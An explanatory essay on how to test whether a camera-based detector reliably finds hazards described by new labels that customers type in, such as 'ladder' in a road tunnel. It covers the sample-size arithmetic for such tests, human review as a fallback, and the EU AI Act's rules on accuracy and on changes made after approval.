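The formula requires independent images, and video supplies few. At ten frames a second, a camera takes 3,000 pictures of one fallen ladder in five minutes, and the detector will probably find the ladder in nearly all of them or nearly none. A common correction divides the number of images by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of images per event and ρ is the correlation between images of the same event. For 30 images of each of 100 ladders, with a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 images count as about 194 independent ones. Even if the detector missed none, the test could only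 show that its miss rate is below about 1.5%. Since the control room needs only one alarm per ladder, it may be simpler to count ladders instead of images.

The same arithmetic applies to other parts of the plan. To show that answers above a confidence threshold are wrong less than 1% of the time, the tester needs 299 such answers without an error. False alarms are measured over time, and three days without one give 95% confidence that the average rate is below one a day, provided those days are typical.

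### Why new labels need a count of classes

These figures concern one class. A vendor who lets customers type in any label is making the broader claim that most labels they might choose will work. More pictures of ladders cannot support this claim, because they all show the same class. In a test of this claim, each class counts as one trial and passes if its miss rate is low enough.

If 59 randomly drawn classes all pass, the vendor can claim with 95% confidence that at least 95% of the possible classes would pass. If exactly 95% would pass, the chance of all 59 passing is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.85%, and if fewer would pass, the chance is lower. If one failure is allowed, the vendor needs to test 93 classes to make the same claim. With only ten classes, the number of unseen classes in the standard animal benchmark, the vendor could claim with the same confidence only that at least 74% would pass, even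 if all ten passed.

Testing 59 classes at the 0.1% level takes 2,995 images per class, or about 177,000 in total. A class with too many misses can still pass its own test by luck up to 5% of the time, which slightly weakens the result. Allowing for this, the vendor can claim that 94.7% of the classes have a miss rate below 0.1%.

The test result depends on how the vendor draws the 59 classes. If they are drawn at random from a list of 2,000 road hazards, the result applies only to that list. Customers will often type in a label because of an event that nobody had listed. If half of their labels come from outside the list, the test guarantees success for only 47.5% of all their labels, because it gives no lower limit on success for the unlisted half. A larger sample from the same list does not help, just as more images of seen classes cannot put a limit on domain shift.

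### Whether testing defeats the purpose

Testing a strict claim about a class can take far more labelled images than learning the class, so anyone with enough images for the test could usually have trained an ordinary classifier on them. Ruling out a miss rate of 0.1% takes 2,995 images, whereas ImageNet has about 1,280 training images per class and prompt tuning used only 16. Someone who has gathered 3,000 pictures of ladders should probably set some aside for training, test the tuned detector on the rest, and retest the old classes, since tuning can harm them.

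Zero-shot recognition keeps its advantage when the claim is looser. Ruling out a 10% miss rate takes 29 images, which may be enough for a tool that suggests pictures for an ecologist to look at. The typed label can also be useful as an additional alarm from its first day, while the operator is still collecting images. Saving only the pictures in which the detector finds a ladder would leave out the ladders it misses, so that collection could not be used to measure the miss rate.

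Stand-in classes reduce the need for pictures of the new class. The vendor picks hazards for which it already has many images, checks that nobody used them to tune the system, and types in their names as a customer would. One would obtain the 59 classes this way. But classes with many pictures also tend to appear often in web captions, which makes them easier to recognize than the rare things a customer may add. If the stand-ins are close to seen classes, the detector may also pass the test by treating each one as its nearest seen class. The vendor should therefore match the stand-ins to the likely new labels on caption frequency, distance from the seen classes and size in the picture.

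Testing on stand-in classes, even well-matched ones, gives only a success rate across classes. If 95% of them pass, the system may still fail on "ladder", and only testing it on pictures of ladders can show whether it does. Where missing one particular hazard could kill someone, stand-ins can help decide whether a label is worth testing, but they cannot replace the test.

### Human review as a fallback

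A person in the control room can dismiss a false alarm but has no alarm to review when the detector misses a ladder. Human review therefore protects against misses only if the person also watches the cameras or the system passes on uncertain cases. Passing on uncertain cases helps only with ladders that score just below the alarm threshold.

The tester has to measure the detector and the guard together, on the same images and with a realistic workload. If the detector misses 5% of ladders, the guard misses 10%, and their errors are independent, both miss the same ladder 0.5% of the time. But if the guard misses every ladder that the detector misses, because those ladders are small and far from a lamp, both miss 5% of ladders and the guard adds nothing. Workload matters because checking 500 false alarms a day at 30 seconds each takes more than four hours, and a guard who has dismissed hundreds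 of them may dismiss a real one.

After release, an operator can find a detector's rare misses more easily by starting from a separate record, such as the log of the crew that clears the road, than by checking random footage. For each fallen ladder in the log, the operator replays the footage and checks whether the detector raised an alarm. With random footage, if one clip in 10,000 shows a fallen ladder, a reviewer needs to watch about 30,000 clips for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The log leaves out ladders that nobody reported, but those are probably few in a tunnel with regular patrols.

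### What current rules and standards ask

Article 15, the main rule on accuracy in the European Union's AI Act, requires "high-risk" systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their life. The tunnel detector would probably count as high-risk, since Annex III covers safety components used in managing road traffic. The provider must declare the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through backup or fail-safe plans.

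Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no miss rate, number of images or method for choosing test classes. It leaves measurement to benchmarks and methods, and requires the Commission to encourage their development. A provider could apparently declare an average over twelve hazards and give no figures for typed labels. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, also identify legal shortcomings in the Act's robustness provisions.

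The rule does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, set the start date at 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for products and safety components under the laws listed in Annex I. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives medical devices as an example of the second group. A system on the market before its start date falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If the tunnel belongs to a public road agency, that deadline would apply to a detector installed today.

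Cars are largely outside these rules because Article 15 does not apply directly to the products in Section B of Annex I, which include cars. The amendment added machinery to the same group and requires the Commission to write matching requirements into the machinery rules, which are to apply by 2 August 2028.

For vehicles, two international standards are more relevant. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the function as designed is inadequate for the situation, such as when a working detector misses a ladder. The standard calls for manufacturers to look for unknown dangerous situations as well as test the known ones. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), also called ISO/PAS 8800, covers AI in the safety-related systems of mass-produced road vehicles. It describes properties that a manufacturer can use to argue that no unreasonable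 risk remains. It deals mainly with machine learning but not with the details of particular methods, so it is unlikely to contain a specific test for typed labels. It also excludes the development of AI elements that are not part of the vehicle, so it would not cover the tunnel's cameras, although it can serve as a reference where a field has no guidance of its own.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finalised guidance in December 2024 on "predetermined change control plans" for AI-enabled medical devices. In each plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and what their effects will be. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. The guidance is more relevant to the problem of new labels than Article 15 is, but it concerns changes made by the manufacturer,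 not by a radiologist who types a new finding into an X-ray reader.

### Who answers for a label added after approval

The AI Act has no specific rule for typed labels, so its general rules on changes apply. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a "substantial modification" as a change after release that the provider's first assessment did not foresee, and that either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. *Article 43*, in its wording before the 2026 amendments, requires a new conformity assessment after such a change, the procedure for showing that a system meets the requirements. It exempts planned changes in systems that keep learning after release, but this exemption does not obviously fit a typed label, because the network's weights stay the same.

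Much therefore depends on the intended purpose, which is the use the vendor originally specified in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. If these describe a detector for twelve named hazards, adding the label "ladder" arguably changes the purpose. If they describe a detector for any object the customer names, the label is within the purpose, but the vendor should have assessed how well such labels work. The 59 classes would be reasonable evidence for this.

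CERRE, a research centre on regulation whose members include Apple and Microsoft, discusses a similar case in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). In its example, a personnel department uses the vendor's settings page to change how a recruitment system weighs applicants and to lower the cut-off for the shortlist. The code and training data stay the same, but the risks may change. CERRE leaves open whether this is a substantial modification and asks for guidance with worked examples of changes that count and changes that don't. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing its guidelines.

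A customer who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, with the duties that follow, so a tunnel operator could take on the legal role of a manufacturer by adding a one-word label. A complete assessment for every new label would be unreasonable, but it would be dangerous to require no testing at all. Under the EU's general guide to product rules, as CERRE describes it, nobody has to repeat tests on aspects that a substantial modification does not affect. For a new label, this would mean testing the label itself, the old labels it competes with, and any other system that acts on the output.

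### Adding "ladder" to the tunnel detector

The operator first has the system record boxes for the new label without acting on them. In the first week it produces 900 false alarms. Most are correctly detected ladders on the roofs of vans, but only a ladder lying on the road is a hazard. Changing the phrase to "ladder on the road" may not help much, because CLIP-type models are poor at representing how objects are arranged. The operator instead asks the vendor for a rule outside the network that keeps a box only if it touches the road surface and stays still for two seconds. In the next three days there are no false alarms, so the rate is probably below one a day.

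Measuring the miss rate requires pictures of fallen ladders, and the tunnel's archive has only four. During night closures, a crew lays out 12 ladders, each in 50 combinations of position and lighting, and the cameras take 600 pictures. The detector misses the ladder in 18 of them, or 3%. If the pictures were independent, the operator could rule out a miss rate above about 4.4%. But all 18 misses involve two dark wooden ladders, which the detector misses in 18% of their pictures. With only 12 ladders, even a test with no misses would show with 95% confidence only that the detector can find at least 78% of the kinds of ladder from which the crew drew its sample. The pictures also include no moving traffic, which can hide a ladder or light it from behind.

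The operator then runs the old test images again with the longer list. If the detector keeps only the best label for each box, some boxes that were labelled "plank" or "barrier" may now be labelled "ladder", and the control room may respond differently to each label. The old images are already labelled, so this test needs only computing time. It could reveal the most harmful effect of the change, a missed pedestrian.

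These results may justify using the ladder label as an additional alarm, provided that detection of the old classes has not worsened and the patrols continue as before. They do not justify relying on the detector to find ladders. Someone may later cut the patrols because the detector "covers" ladders, so the approval should state what the label is for. It should also record the exact phrase, threshold, extra rule, model version and approver's name. If the vendor updates the model, the phrase gets a new vector and the approval lapses until someone repeats the tests.

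Monitoring will be slow. If ten ladders a year fall in the tunnel, it will take almost six years to collect 59, enough to rule out a 5% miss rate if the detector misses none of them. It will take more than nine years if the operator decides at the start to allow one miss. Operators of similar tunnels could pool their records, although each has different cameras and lighting. Under the AI Act, the provider must collect and review this data. The European Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. When customers type their own labels, the vendor can monitor the detector only if they report which words they have added and which objects it missed.
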